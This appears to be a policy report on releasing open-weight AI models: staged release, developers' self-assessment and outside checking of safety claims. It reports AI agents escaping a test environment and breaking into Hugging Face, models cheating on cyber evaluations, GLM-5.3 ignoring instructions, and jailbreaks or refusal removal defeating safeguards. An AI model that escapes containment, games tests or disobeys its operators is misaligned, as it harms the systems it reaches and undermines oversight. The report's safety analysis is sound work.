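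Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the results both to the model and to the organisation's progress, over a few months, in directing models and filtering out their false alarms. Defenders who get early access need time to learn to use the model as well as time to fix what they find.

A developer can learn about ordinary misuse by monitoring public access to a hosted model. It learns less about serious attackers, who have good reason to avoid a monitored service if they expect to download the weights soon. A month with little detected misuse is therefore weak evidence that releasing the weights will be safe.

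Thinking Machines argues that hosted fine-tuning provides most of the benefits of openness, though it accepts that this step allows more harm than ordinary access. It has a commercial interest in this step because it sells such a service, Tinker. Defenders do benefit from fine-tuning. For example, the team that won the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, fine-tuned a model to find and fix software flaws.

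Researchers can learn why a model's safeguards fail if they have access to its internals. Researchers studying open weights found that they could remove refusals by changing a single direction in a model's internal activity, and that safety training mainly affects the first few words of an answer. Vetted researchers could do similar work on a model too dangerous to publish.

Thinking Machines says that the sequence does not have to end with publishing the weights. At each step, a developer should choose the most open option that the evidence supports. The developer must also move through the steps quickly, or defenders will be studying a model that other models have already surpassed.

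The company admits it has not yet written the conditions for moving to the next step or stopping. It leaves open what evidence should justify the next step, how uncertainty should affect the decision, which changes should pause a release, and how to measure society's readiness. It plans to publish a fuller framework with access criteria and stop conditions. Until then, a developer could follow the sequence by moving to each step on a preset date.

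### GLM-5.3 before its release

On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reported that Z.ai would use the time for safety evaluations and security hardening. Selected security partners would test the model in controlled settings first.

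Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, says that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that all its gains came from further training. It describes the model's hacking ability as "emergent" and says it developed faster than the company expected. Z.ai had deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities, but *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, says the company did not intend the model to become so much better at exploiting them.

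The card's scores fit this account:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding known flaws | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench: progress towards working exploits | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym: exploits completed, out of 869 tasks | 29 | 105 | 181 | 216 |

The ExploitGym figures are for a nominal two-hour limit. *GLM-5.3*, a post on the blog of the Italian technology company noze, points out that Z.ai adjusted the limit for each model's speed, so the tests did not last two actual hours. Z.ai also doesn't list the closed models among those it tested on ExploitGym, so their scores probably came from elsewhere.

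Before the announcement, Z.ai had worked with two universities and several Chinese security companies, including Qi An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab, to search real software for flaws. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that they verified 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects. The article classes more than 1,000 of these as medium-to-high risk, while Axios describes a similar number as critical or high severity.

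Before the weights came out, Z.ai's public ledger listed 53 of these flaws as disclosed and 2,383 as under embargo, according to baeke.info (2026). The public could therefore check only about 2% of them. Security teams routinely keep flaws secret until the software's owners have fixed them, so the embargo is not a sign that Z.ai was hiding anything. But it made the length of the delay important, because anyone with the weights could use the model to look for the same flaws.

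It is unclear how closed the model was during those two weeks. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) describes a limited release to trusted partners, and Axios reported that only selected partners had access. But the DeepLearning.AI article, written while the weights were still unreleased, lists prices for using GLM-5.3 through Z.ai's API and coding subscriptions. If paying customers could already use the model, Z.ai had moved to monitored public access and was withholding only the weights.

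### What came out with the weights

Z.ai announced the weights on 28 August, though noze says they appeared on Hugging Face on 25 August, three days before the deadline. The licence is permissive but, unusually, requires any company with more than $10 billion in annual revenue to pass a security review by Z.ai before selling access to the model. Z.ai decides what the review covers. The requirement gives Z.ai some influence over the largest cloud companies, but not over criminals who download the weights.

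The model card covers benchmarks thoroughly, including the software, settings and time limits for the cyber tests and how Z.ai restricted internet access so that the model couldn't cheat. But it does not mention the two-week safety evaluation, and it includes no results from the partners, refusal rates or tests of a version fine-tuned for harm. It also does not describe the hardening or state what result would have stopped the release. The framework that Z.ai wrote with Concordia AI, which recommends staged release for models in its yellow zone, did not appear until November.

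The card's main cyber scores are the same ones Z.ai published on 14 August. The hardening may have changed the model's refusals but not its abilities, or Z.ai may not have repeated the tests. Readers can't tell whether the scores apply to the exact weights they download.

A smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, had no comparable delay. It had been available on several platforms as Ox Alpha, and Z.ai released its weights the same week it revealed what the model was. By noze's count, people had downloaded Flash about 441,000 times by 2 September, and the larger model about 94,000 times. The blogger jyn, in *a year to fix security*, warned that almost anyone with some savings could run Flash day and night, and that it could carry out attacks with very little human help. If that is right, Z.ai delayed one model for safety while releasing a cheaper one that posed some of the same danger. The GLM-5.3 card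 gives no cyber scores for Flash, so readers can't use it to check this.

### How people reacted

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded on 17 August with a post that linked to the GLM-5.3 announcement. He warned that open-weight models with leading or near-leading cyber skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". A few weeks earlier, OpenAI's own agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. He called this a preview of what typical attackers would soon be able to do, and urged organisations to scan their systems with AI before attackers did. OpenAI sells AI for this purpose and competes with Z.ai, but the advice is sensible whichever company's model is used.

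Others emphasised the benefits. Guillermo Rauch, who runs the web-hosting company Vercel, said his engineers had tried GLM-5.3 for finding bugs and that he expected its low cost to help defenders. Z.ai launched OpenVuln, a service that scans code with the model, and offered scans to maintainers of open-source software. "An open world cannot have only open attack surfaces," the company wrote. It also acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public.

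The best example of defensive use is Hugging Face's investigation of the break-in by OpenAI's agents. It used the previous model, GLM-5.2, because the safeguards on leading American models blocked its requests. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI told The Next Web that this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can change its own.

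The DeepLearning.AI article suggested that the alarm might be greater than the threat. It cited tests by the American and British institutes in July, in which the open-weight Kimi K3 failed to achieve arbitrary code execution on any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, achieved it on 20 on average. But Kimi K3 scored only 32.2% on ExploitBench in Z.ai's table, so its failure was weak evidence of what GLM-5.3 could do.

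### Attack and defence after release

Outside testers soon confirmed that GLM-5.3 was unusually capable for an open-weight model. In October, the security company Irregular reported that GLM-5.3 had completed 3 of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026). In separate tests, the model repeatedly ignored instructions. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that the model's ability to write attack code was more than twice its predecessor's (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026).

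Fasano and colleagues got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts, depending on the test, using simple techniques that failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models. Anthropic is a rival with an interest in that comparison, but the result is consistent with the US government's assessment of GLM-5.2, in which CAISI found that the safeguards allowed the model to help develop exploits.

Epoch AI's Firefox experiment tested a more specific danger, the patch gap, which is the time between a security fix becoming public and the update reaching users. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3's attacks worked on every Firefox version released between 17 September and 26 October. A victim only had to visit a web page for the attacker to read files from their computer.

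The team spent more than $100,000 on Firefox, including the work of building a realistic test environment, and the figure of $1,000 per attack leaves out most of that. The total is a lot for the unsophisticated hacker they meant to imitate, though later attackers might avoid some of the cost. The team also spent about $100,000 on similar attacks against Google Chrome, but those attacks failed.

Anthropic had already reported that Claude Mythos Preview could turn Firefox fixes into working exploits, but people needed Anthropic's permission to use that model. With GLM-5.3, they could use a model with the same ability without Anthropic's permission, and they didn't even need to download it. Epoch AI's team used hosted copies, and no provider, including Z.ai, refused or stepped in. The team had described the work as a security exercise, but says its actions otherwise looked like a real attacker's.

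The same experiment helped Firefox's users. The most recent attacks also relied on an unpublished flaw, which Ament and colleagues reported to Mozilla. Mozilla fixed it on 27 October. The researchers recommend that developers keep security fixes private until they can ship them, and ship them faster. They don't say whether open-weight models will help attackers or defenders more overall.

A longer delay would not have closed the patch gap. Early access helps defenders clear a backlog of old flaws, but each new fix that Mozilla publishes gives attackers another flaw to exploit before users receive the update. Extra weeks would have helped mainly if Mozilla and others had used them to change how they release updates. Project Glasswing had already given some defenders more than four months with a comparable model before GLM-5.3's weights appeared. Z.ai's delay added about two weeks for partners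 it chose.

### A delay without pass criteria

Z.ai did more than many open-weight developers have. It warned people about a dangerous ability, gave some defenders a head start and explained its benchmarks in enough detail for others to repeat them. Outsiders could reasonably conclude that the company took the risk seriously, and later tests supported much of what it had said about the model's abilities.

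Outside observers could not conclude that GLM-5.3 had passed a safety evaluation, because Z.ai never said what passing meant. The public record is consistent with the partners finding nothing serious, finding problems that Z.ai fixed or decided to accept, or having too little time to find much. Z.ai also announced the release date along with the evaluation, which makes it harder to believe that a bad result would have stopped the release. Z.ai may have had private criteria for stopping it, but nobody outside the company could hold it to them.

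Testers found weak safeguards afterwards, but without scores from before the two weeks, nobody can tell whether the hardening had improved GLM-5.3. Stronger refusals would have been a limited gain anyway, since users can train them away. Patching was probably the best reason for the delay, because a repaired flaw stays repaired whatever people do to the model. Yet Z.ai did not report in its model card how many of the 2,383 embargoed flaws had been fixed by the time the weights came out.

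Z.ai could have made the delay much more informative by publishing a release rule on 14 August. For example, it could have promised to release the weights once software owners had fixed 90% of the serious flaws its partners had found, as long as a version fine-tuned for hacking stayed below a stated score. The ledger could then have shown the number of fixes without revealing the remaining flaws. Such a rule would need a procedure for owners who never respond, or one abandoned project could hold up the release indefinitely.

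## Where self-assessment falls short

Z.ai set the terms of GLM-5.3's two-week evaluation, judged the results and published the weights. This was a self-assessment, in which the developer chooses the threshold, runs the test, interprets the result and makes the release decision. OpenAI did the same with gpt-oss, although it asked outsiders to comment on its tests. A mistake in any one of these four steps can lead a developer to release a dangerous model, even if it does the other three well.

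### Four ways to go wrong

A developer may set its threshold too high. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Meta Frontier AI Framework* made this complaint about the cyber threshold in Meta's first safety framework, from February 2025. Better testing can't fix this, since a model could pass an honest test and still be very useful to criminals. In August 2026, SiliconANGLE reported that Meta's board was adopting a structure that would let it define the criteria for judging releases. That may take the choice away from the people who build the models, but Meta would still set its own threshold.

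A developer with a sensible threshold may still test badly or not at all. The Future of Life Institute's table *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists three of seven developers as having reported no tests. Of those that reported hacking tests, one gave a model 30 attempts at each challenge and another gave 12. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced the company's first framework in April 2026, uses ten attempts.

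These choices, such as how many attempts a model gets, can decide the result. A model with a 5% chance of solving a challenge on each independent attempt has a 40% chance of solving it at least once in 10 attempts, 46% in 12 and 79% in 30. Meta requires harder tests once a model reaches 75% on any category of simple hacking challenges. This model would be well below that threshold with 10 attempts but above it with 30.

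Honest people can also interpret the same scores differently. OpenAI judged its fine-tuned gpt-oss below High in biology, although the model had beaten the experts on written knowledge. That judgment was reasonable, but someone who thought written knowledge was the main obstacle for attackers might have been more worried.

Finally, a good assessment doesn't guarantee a good decision. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's method for testing whether an attacker could fine-tune gpt-oss to the High level (*gpt-oss methodology review*, 2025). The experiments covered biology and cybersecurity but not AI self-improvement, the third danger OpenAI tracks. METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea, and OpenAI made that decision alone.

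### What developers publish

The most recent broad survey of testing is *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, from the research organisation RAND. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released from 2025 through April 2026. They argue that existing evaluation practices, largely designed for closed models, don't account for the particular risks of open weights. They proposed practices better suited to open models and checked each family against four of them. Only one family met all four, and most met none.

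This result means that gpt-oss, the best-documented example of worst-case testing, is a poor guide to how developers usually behave. The other 36 families are not necessarily dangerous, since some open models are too weak to cause much concern. Outside reviewers can also give credit only for work they can find out about.

Casper and colleagues had found much the same in a smaller survey. They took the ten organisations with the most downloads on Hugging Face that had released a general-purpose model in 2025, and read the technical report for each one's most popular model. They looked for five kinds of safeguard:

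| Safeguard | Reports that mention it, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Choosing training data for safety | 6 |
| Training the model to resist tampering | 0 |
| Testing tampered versions | 1 (gpt-oss) |
| Staged release | 0 |
| Ways to trace a model's copies and origins | 0 |

Even the six mentions of training data vary a lot in length. IBM gave the subject its own section in its report on Granite 3.3, while Alibaba and Google gave it one to three sentences each. The reports on DeepSeek R1, Z.ai's GLM-4.5 and two other models mention none of the five safeguards.

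Casper and colleagues warn that a developer may have used a safeguard without mentioning it. Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia had also released separate filter models, which the survey left out because users can switch them off. The two surveys aren't fully independent, because Stephen Casper worked on both. Practice has also changed somewhat since. Thinking Machines reported tests of fine-tuned versions of Inkling in July 2026, and Z.ai staged the release of GLM-5.3 the following month.

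Independent researchers can't always make up for gaps in developers' self-assessments. According to Casper and colleagues, some major open-weight developers don't consistently promise legal protection to people who test their safeguards in good faith, and even hinder this testing with legal or technical obstacles.

Özcan and colleagues found large differences between developers in July 2025. Anthropic graded its models on an internal scale of dangerous capability but had not disclosed the tests and thresholds behind its warning about Claude Opus 4. Mistral, the leading French developer, offered a framework for moderating users' inputs but no further capability testing. The Centre for Future Generations had earlier found that some companies had no structured safety framework.

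National strategy adds to these differences. Özcan and colleagues describe Mistral's open models as part of France's effort to gain technological sovereignty. In China, Alibaba and DeepSeek mostly published their models' weights, though it was unclear whether the government would always allow this. The United States seemed likely to encourage open models up to a certain level of capability and protect the strongest models as national security assets. Governments could therefore want different release decisions for the same model even if they agreed on how dangerous it was.

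### One model under three frameworks

OpenAI, Meta, and the partnership of Concordia AI and Z.ai all say that testers should consider what an attacker could do by modifying an open-weight model, but they differ on what should follow from the result. The OpenAI column describes the April 2025 framework that OpenAI used for gpt-oss.

| | OpenAI | Meta | Concordia AI and Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra test for open weights | Fine-tune the model as an attacker might | Train it for dangerous tasks to estimate its upper limit | Assume a well-resourced attacker has modified it |
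| Threshold for open weights | Same as for hosted models | Same as for hosted models | Lower than for hosted models |
| If a model crosses it | Release only with sufficient safeguards | Release only if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower | Staged or restricted release, or none |
| Who decides | Company leaders, advised by an internal panel | The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk | The developer, with outside audits for the most capable models |

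Meta said when it announced the framework that the same standards apply to open, closed and API releases. In practice, the test is harder to pass for open weights, because Meta also considers attackers who can keep training the model.

The same model could pass one of these frameworks and fail another. Suppose a model crosses the High threshold in biology, but its developer has trained it to refuse dangerous requests. OpenAI would find it very hard to justify an open release, because its case for release would depend on the model staying below High even after an attack.

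Meta's rules leave more room for interpretation. As an example of what it would accept, Meta says that a model rated above "moderate or lower" should refuse or respond safely to at least 80% of the requests in BioTIER, a test of information relevant to biological weapons, and at least 40% under a "typical" set of adversarial attacks. Few open-weight models would pass if those attacks include fine-tuning. If the attacks are limited to prompts, a model could pass even though anyone with the weights could remove its refusals. Elsewhere Meta commits to considering attackers who retrain open models, which favours the stricter reading, but Meta's own officers would decide how to apply the rules.

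GLM-5.3 is a real model that Meta and Z.ai might have disagreed about. Under Meta's rules, one sign of High cyber risk is working code for an agent that exploits a critical vulnerability in popular software. In October 2026, Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build working attacks on Firefox that could read a victim's files. Meta calls a vulnerability critical only if exploiting it could plausibly lead to widespread casualties or significant financial loss, so a lenient assessor might not count these attacks. A strict assessor probably would, because Firefox has many users and their files can include financial records.

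Meta would then have needed safeguards strong enough to bring the risk back down. Anthropic's researchers got past GLM-5.3's safeguards with simple techniques. But Z.ai had published the model's weights in August, before anyone had demonstrated the Firefox attacks. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 demonstrating them, and Meta's testers might not have made the same effort before a release.

### The argument from incentives

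Critics of self-assessment can accept that developers employ honest and capable testers. Their argument is about the situation those testers work in:

1. A developer benefits from releasing a model, while other people bear much of the harm if it turns out to be dangerous.
2. The developer can revise its rules if they get in the way.
3. The developer chooses which results to publish.
4. A favourable self-assessment is therefore weaker evidence of safety than the same finding from someone without these incentives and powers.

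Self-assessment can mislead the public even if no developer lies. As a made-up example, suppose developers assess 100 models, 20 of which are too dangerous to publish. Careful testing catches 16 of the 20, so 84 models pass and 4 of them, about 5%, are dangerous. If commercial pressure leads developers to explain away half of the 16 warnings, 92 models pass and 12 of them, about 13%, are dangerous. In both cases, the public would read that each model that passed was "below the threshold." Nobody knows how often developers explain warnings away.

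#### Commercial pressure

On 10 August 2026, Meta released Muse Glimmer, its first open model in more than a year. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reported that the company also promised to open the weights of a more powerful model, Muse Spark 1.2, within weeks. In an essay published the same day, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that American open models should be the best in the world and that policymakers should remove the hurdles that make it harder for them to compete, according to Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026).

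Meta's own framework requires it to update its safety report when it moves a model from closed to open release. Meta had already publicly promised to publish the weights, so a bad result would have been embarrassing as well as expensive. That doesn't show that Meta got a bad result or would have ignored one.

Developers can profit from a model they give away. Özcan and colleagues note that an open release may encourage other companies to adopt the model or increase demand for the developer's other products. A company can also make money by keeping a model closed and charging for access, so commercial pressure doesn't always favour open weights. The pressure to release them is strongest for a company whose business plan depends on being known for open models.

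#### Freedom to revise the rules

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve developers, all of which include a procedure for updating the policy. Developers need one because a policy written in 2024 would not cover dangers that became clear later. But it also lets a developer loosen a rule just before that rule would block a release.

Meta's revision in April 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell which has happened. In its change log, Meta lists these changes:

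| | First framework | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main test for High or Critical | Model could "uniquely enable" a threat scenario | Model could "substantially contribute to" one |
| Action at High | "Do not release" | "Deploy with mitigations" |
| Action at Critical | "Stop" | "Develop with Mitigations" |

The new test is stricter, because a model can contribute substantially to an attack without being essential to it. The new actions sound much weaker, but under the Effective Altruism Forum post's earlier interpretation, the first framework already allowed an external release once Meta had mitigated the danger, and required Meta to stop development only if mitigation failed. The wording may therefore have changed more than the substance. Meta also added loss of control as a category of risk.

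The revision is evidence that Meta can change its own rules, but not that it has misused that freedom. The greater concern is that the same two officers hold so many of the powers involved. The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign a model's risk level, either can approve its release, and both confirm changes to the framework. Employees can report breaches in confidence, and Meta promises to protect them from retaliation, but their reports go to these two officers as well as an internal governance team. Meta's board oversees the whole process.

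#### Selective publication

Llama 4 is the critics' clearest documented example. Meta released it without a public assessment against its own framework. Özcan and colleagues point out that the framework didn't commit Meta to disclosing anything, so Meta hadn't broken a promise. Meta may have run every test in the framework and found nothing wrong, but outsiders couldn't tell whether it had run any of them, and the weights were already public.

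### What developers can say in reply

Developers usually know their models best. They have the weights before anyone else, along with the training data, earlier versions and the computing power to run large experiments. OpenAI attacked gpt-oss with the in-house software it used to train its reasoning models. METR and the other reviewers initially received an early draft of the paper with preliminary results, and a reviewer working from a draft can easily miss a problem the draft omits.

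Developers' inside knowledge of their models is a good reason for them to do much of the testing. It is a weaker reason to let them choose the risk threshold, because how much risk the public should accept isn't a technical fact about the model. Inside knowledge also has limits. For example, OpenAI improved its tests of gpt-oss on the advice of outside reviewers.

Concern for reputation may also make developers more careful, since a company that publishes a dangerous model could lose customers and attract regulation. Consistent with this, Meta committed a year after Llama 4 to publishing a safety report for each frontier model it released, open or closed. Its *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* sets out the evidence and internal procedure behind one launch decision. *Muse Glimmer 30B*, the model card for Meta's open-weight Muse Glimmer, rates the model's chemical and biological risk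 as moderate or lower. Criticism may have prompted this change, but regulation may have too. Meta mentions regulation as one thing that could lead it to publish further reports.

Reputation can encourage safety only if customers notice the difference between careful and careless developers, and care about it. DeepSeek R1 and GLM-4.5 were among the most downloaded models of 2025 even though their technical reports mention none of the safeguards in Casper and colleagues' survey. More safety work might have made them even more popular, but the lack of it didn't stop many people from downloading them.

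The best evidence for self-assessment is that developers sometimes publish findings against their own interest. OpenAI's own researchers, Wallace and colleagues, reported that attackers could remove gpt-oss's refusals and that releasing the model might add a little biological capability. OpenAI could have published only the released version's refusal rates, as other developers had done, and few people would have complained.

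Still, these findings didn't stop the release. A published result that prevented a release the developer wanted would be more convincing. OpenAI came closer with Astra, whose Critical rating required the company to strengthen its safeguards before release.

Candour can also put a developer at a disadvantage. By publishing its attack on gpt-oss, OpenAI gave critics specific scores and methods to question. DeepSeek gave them almost nothing to question when it released V3.1 two weeks later, so they could complain only about the lack of disclosure. As long as disclosure is voluntary, a developer with worrying results can withhold them to avoid harder questions.

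## How a safety claim can be checked from outside

Thinking Machines concluded that publishing Inkling's weights was "not likely to add material risk" beyond what existing open-weight models posed. Outsiders have to check this conclusion in parts, because it depends on several smaller claims that need different kinds of evidence.

### Splitting the Inkling claim

The company's argument works only if all five statements in this table are true.

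| Statement | Evidence needed | Who could check it before release | Who could check it after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scores are correct | Prompts, settings, scoring rules and full records of the tests | Testers to whom the company gives access | Anyone who can run the model, if the company publishes the tests |
| The testers tried hard enough | Methods, training data and budget for the modified versions, including what failed | Specialists who can see the fine-tuning work | Anyone with the skill and money to attack the model harder |
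| The baseline was fair | Names and versions of the other models, and how testers modified them | Anyone, if the company publishes the list, because people can already download those models | The same people, on the same condition |
| The company tested the weights it released | A fingerprint of the tested files | Testers, who can record the fingerprint | Anyone who downloads the model and has the recorded fingerprint |
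| The scores support the conclusion about risk | The written argument and its assumptions about attackers and defenders | Experts in weapons, hacking and defence | Anyone who can read the argument, with some evidence from real use |

Scores can be wrong even if a developer reports them honestly. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that finds a shortcut to the answer can score as well as one that does the work. A checker therefore needs both the totals and the transcripts, which record what the model did step by step. The compliant variants of Inkling have no published total for outsiders to compare with their own.

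AISI has also found that letting AI agents use more computing power changes how capable they appear. If an outsider got a much higher score than Thinking Machines' testers, that would show the testers had done too little, but the same score would not show they had done enough, since both teams might have missed the same technique.

The baseline is the easiest part to check early, but Thinking Machines does not name the models it compared with its compliant variants of Inkling, or say whether it removed those models' refusals too. If the other models still refused, the comparison would have made Inkling look worse than it should, which at least errs on the side of caution. If the other models had hacking training that Inkling lacked, the comparison would have made Inkling look too safe.

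Even perfect test scores would not fully measure a model's risk. Thinking Machines accepts that showing a model does not advance the most dangerous abilities is "important but not sufficient". It says it also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and audio could make harmful help easier to use. But the image and audio tests it describes pair harmful prompts with harmless ones, so they mainly measure what the model refuses. Testers could check whether images make help easier to use by asking novices to photograph a failed laboratory procedure and seeing whether Inkling helps them more than a text-only model does.

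Doubts about the separate statements add up. Suppose an outsider is 90% confident in each of the five and thinks errors in them would be unrelated. The chance that all five are true is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If somebody confirmed the scores beyond doubt, the chance would rise only to 0.9⁴, or about 66%. These figures describe how likely the argument is to hold, and Inkling could still be safe to release if it failed.

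### Why release makes checking easier but later

Nobody needs Thinking Machines' permission to rerun a benchmark on Inkling, train away its refusals or publish what they find. Testers of closed models depend much more on the developer. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how the company gave outside testers early versions of GPT-5. Some tested it with and without its safeguards, and others could read the model's reasoning. The contract excerpts OpenAI published with the article require testers to get the company's written approval before publishing.

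With an open-weight model, outsiders gain this freedom just as the developer loses the ability to withdraw the model. Epoch AI reported its Firefox attacks about two months after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. If Epoch AI had been able to run the experiment in early August, Z.ai could have delayed the release. The developer of a closed model can act on a finding made after release by adding a filter or taking the model offline.

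A check done after the weights are released can still show defenders what to prepare for, correct the baseline for later releases and give the developer a reason to be more careful next time, but it can't protect anyone from the copies already in circulation.

Some facts about a model's training remain hidden even after its weights are released, because the weights contain no readable record of it. If a model knows little about dangerous viruses, its developer may have filtered the training data, suppressed the knowledge after training, or built a weak model. Fine-tuning can help distinguish these explanations, since suppressed knowledge tends to return quickly, while O'Brien and colleagues found that knowledge filtered from the training data returned much more slowly. But fine-tuning can't show which documents the developer removed or how many the developer missed.

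An outsider also can't tell from the weights how the developer decided to release them. Staff may have objected, or the developer may have left an alarming result out of the model card. To find this out in time to affect the release, an outsider would need internal records or employees willing to talk beforehand.

### Repeating the developer's tests

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, describes three functions of outside assessment in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). "Confirmation" means examining the developer's own tests and reasoning, "robustness" means testing the same safety claim by different methods, and "supplementation" means lending a developer expertise or staff that it lacks. Supplementation can improve a test, but it doesn't check the developer's claim.

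Inkling's four outside testers mainly provided robustness checks. Thinking Machines does not mention any outsider repeating its fine-tuning study or reviewing the study's design. The experiment that matters most to an open release therefore seems to lack outside confirmation.

The most direct way to confirm a safety claim is replication, in which outsiders rerun the developer's tests. They need a nearly identical model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules. The Frontier Model Forum suggests concentrating on results that are surprising, important for safety or close to a threshold. Replication can expose programming mistakes, biased scoring and models that respond very differently to slightly reworded prompts.

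Two teams can run the same test on the same model correctly and get different scores, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of solving each of 100 tasks. Two runs will typically differ by 5 or 6 points, and about one pair in twenty will differ by 14 points or more. If each team averages ten runs, their averages will differ by more than 4 points only about one time in twenty. Real scores usually vary less than this, because a model will solve some tasks nearly every time and others almost never. Even so, a replicator needs several runs before disputing a developer's figure.

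A more basic weakness of replication is that it repeats any fault in the test's design. If a biology test measures textbook knowledge but attackers mostly lack practical skill, a perfect replication will give the same misleading score.

### Testing by other methods

Outsiders can avoid inheriting such faults by designing their own tests. AISI did so to check OpenAI's claim that its Astra models are dangerously good at hacking. By OpenAI's definition, a model meets the Critical threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

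AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network, with the security company SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. In many earlier tests of this kind, the builders had left a weak point for the model to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says that this network had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports these results:

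| Model | Runs in which it took over the network | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier simulated networks. AISI said the results supported OpenAI's view that both models meet the Critical threshold. The results are strong evidence for the part of the definition about attacks on hardened targets, but they come from a single network. That network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended.

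A second outside team also found a large jump from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of hard challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the most difficult group. Because the two teams used different tasks, a quirk of one test is unlikely to explain the result.

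A claim that a model is dangerous is easier to verify than a safety claim like the one about Inkling, because a model might fail a test only because the testers needed better tools. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy are therefore weaker evidence about its limits than Astra's successes are about its abilities. Thinking Machines' outside testers reported that they had not found certain dangers, so the strength of their evidence depends on how thoroughly they searched.

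AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that the models' cyber safeguards were off, so the results do not describe public use. They help verify the Critical rating but can't show whether OpenAI's safeguards were good enough for release. By Constantin's account, AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November. It published the results on 1 December, about two weeks after the launch. That delay matters less for a model that OpenAI can still restrict. If OpenAI had published the weights at launch, the public would have seen the findings too late to object.

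### The review of OpenAI's gpt-oss method

Sometimes outsiders can't easily rerun a test or build a better one. When OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss as an attacker might, it used equipment and expertise that few organisations outside the largest AI companies have. So it asked METR, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review its method instead.

The review took several weeks. OpenAI gave the reviewers records of the model's test runs and details of the fine-tuning, then collected their structured recommendations. According to the gpt-oss model card, the reviewers made 22 recommendations and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they marked as highly urgent.

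OpenAI changed the experiments by adding training data on fixing faulty laboratory protocols, replacing an outdated virology test with a newer version and trying stronger software tools around the model. It also wrote TroubleshootingBench, the test based on unpublished protocols. Other changes clarified the assumptions about attackers and the expert scores. OpenAI rejected advice to drop ProtocolQA, a test the reviewers thought flawed, because it believed the test still provided useful evidence.

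The reviewers improved the evidence. TroubleshootingBench gave readers more information about the model's practical skill and the difference its release might make.

The reviewers confirmed the method more than the results, although OpenAI describes this work as "confirmation of the claims". They could say that an experiment was well designed or notice an oddity in the records they received, but they could not run the model to check whether OpenAI had carried out the experiment correctly. The Frontier Model Forum warns that reviews of this kind miss errors that appear only when somebody runs a test.

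OpenAI's practical objection to outside replication is reasonable, but reviewers could still choose a few extra experiments and watch the developer run them on its own computers. This would take fewer resources than repeating the whole study, and the developer would not know in advance which results it would have to reproduce.

### Setting out the safety argument

A reviewer can also examine how a developer gets from its results to its decision. This is much easier if the developer writes a safety case, which AISI defines as "a structured argument that an AI system is safe" in a particular setting. The developer states its main claim, the smaller claims that support it, the evidence for each, and the assumptions they depend on.

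Thinking Machines did not present its reasoning as a formal safety case, but a reviewer could rewrite much of it as one:

| Supporting claim | Evidence the company offers | Assumption to examine |
|---|---|---|
| Inkling does not extend the most dangerous abilities available | Internal and outside tests | The testers would have found such abilities |
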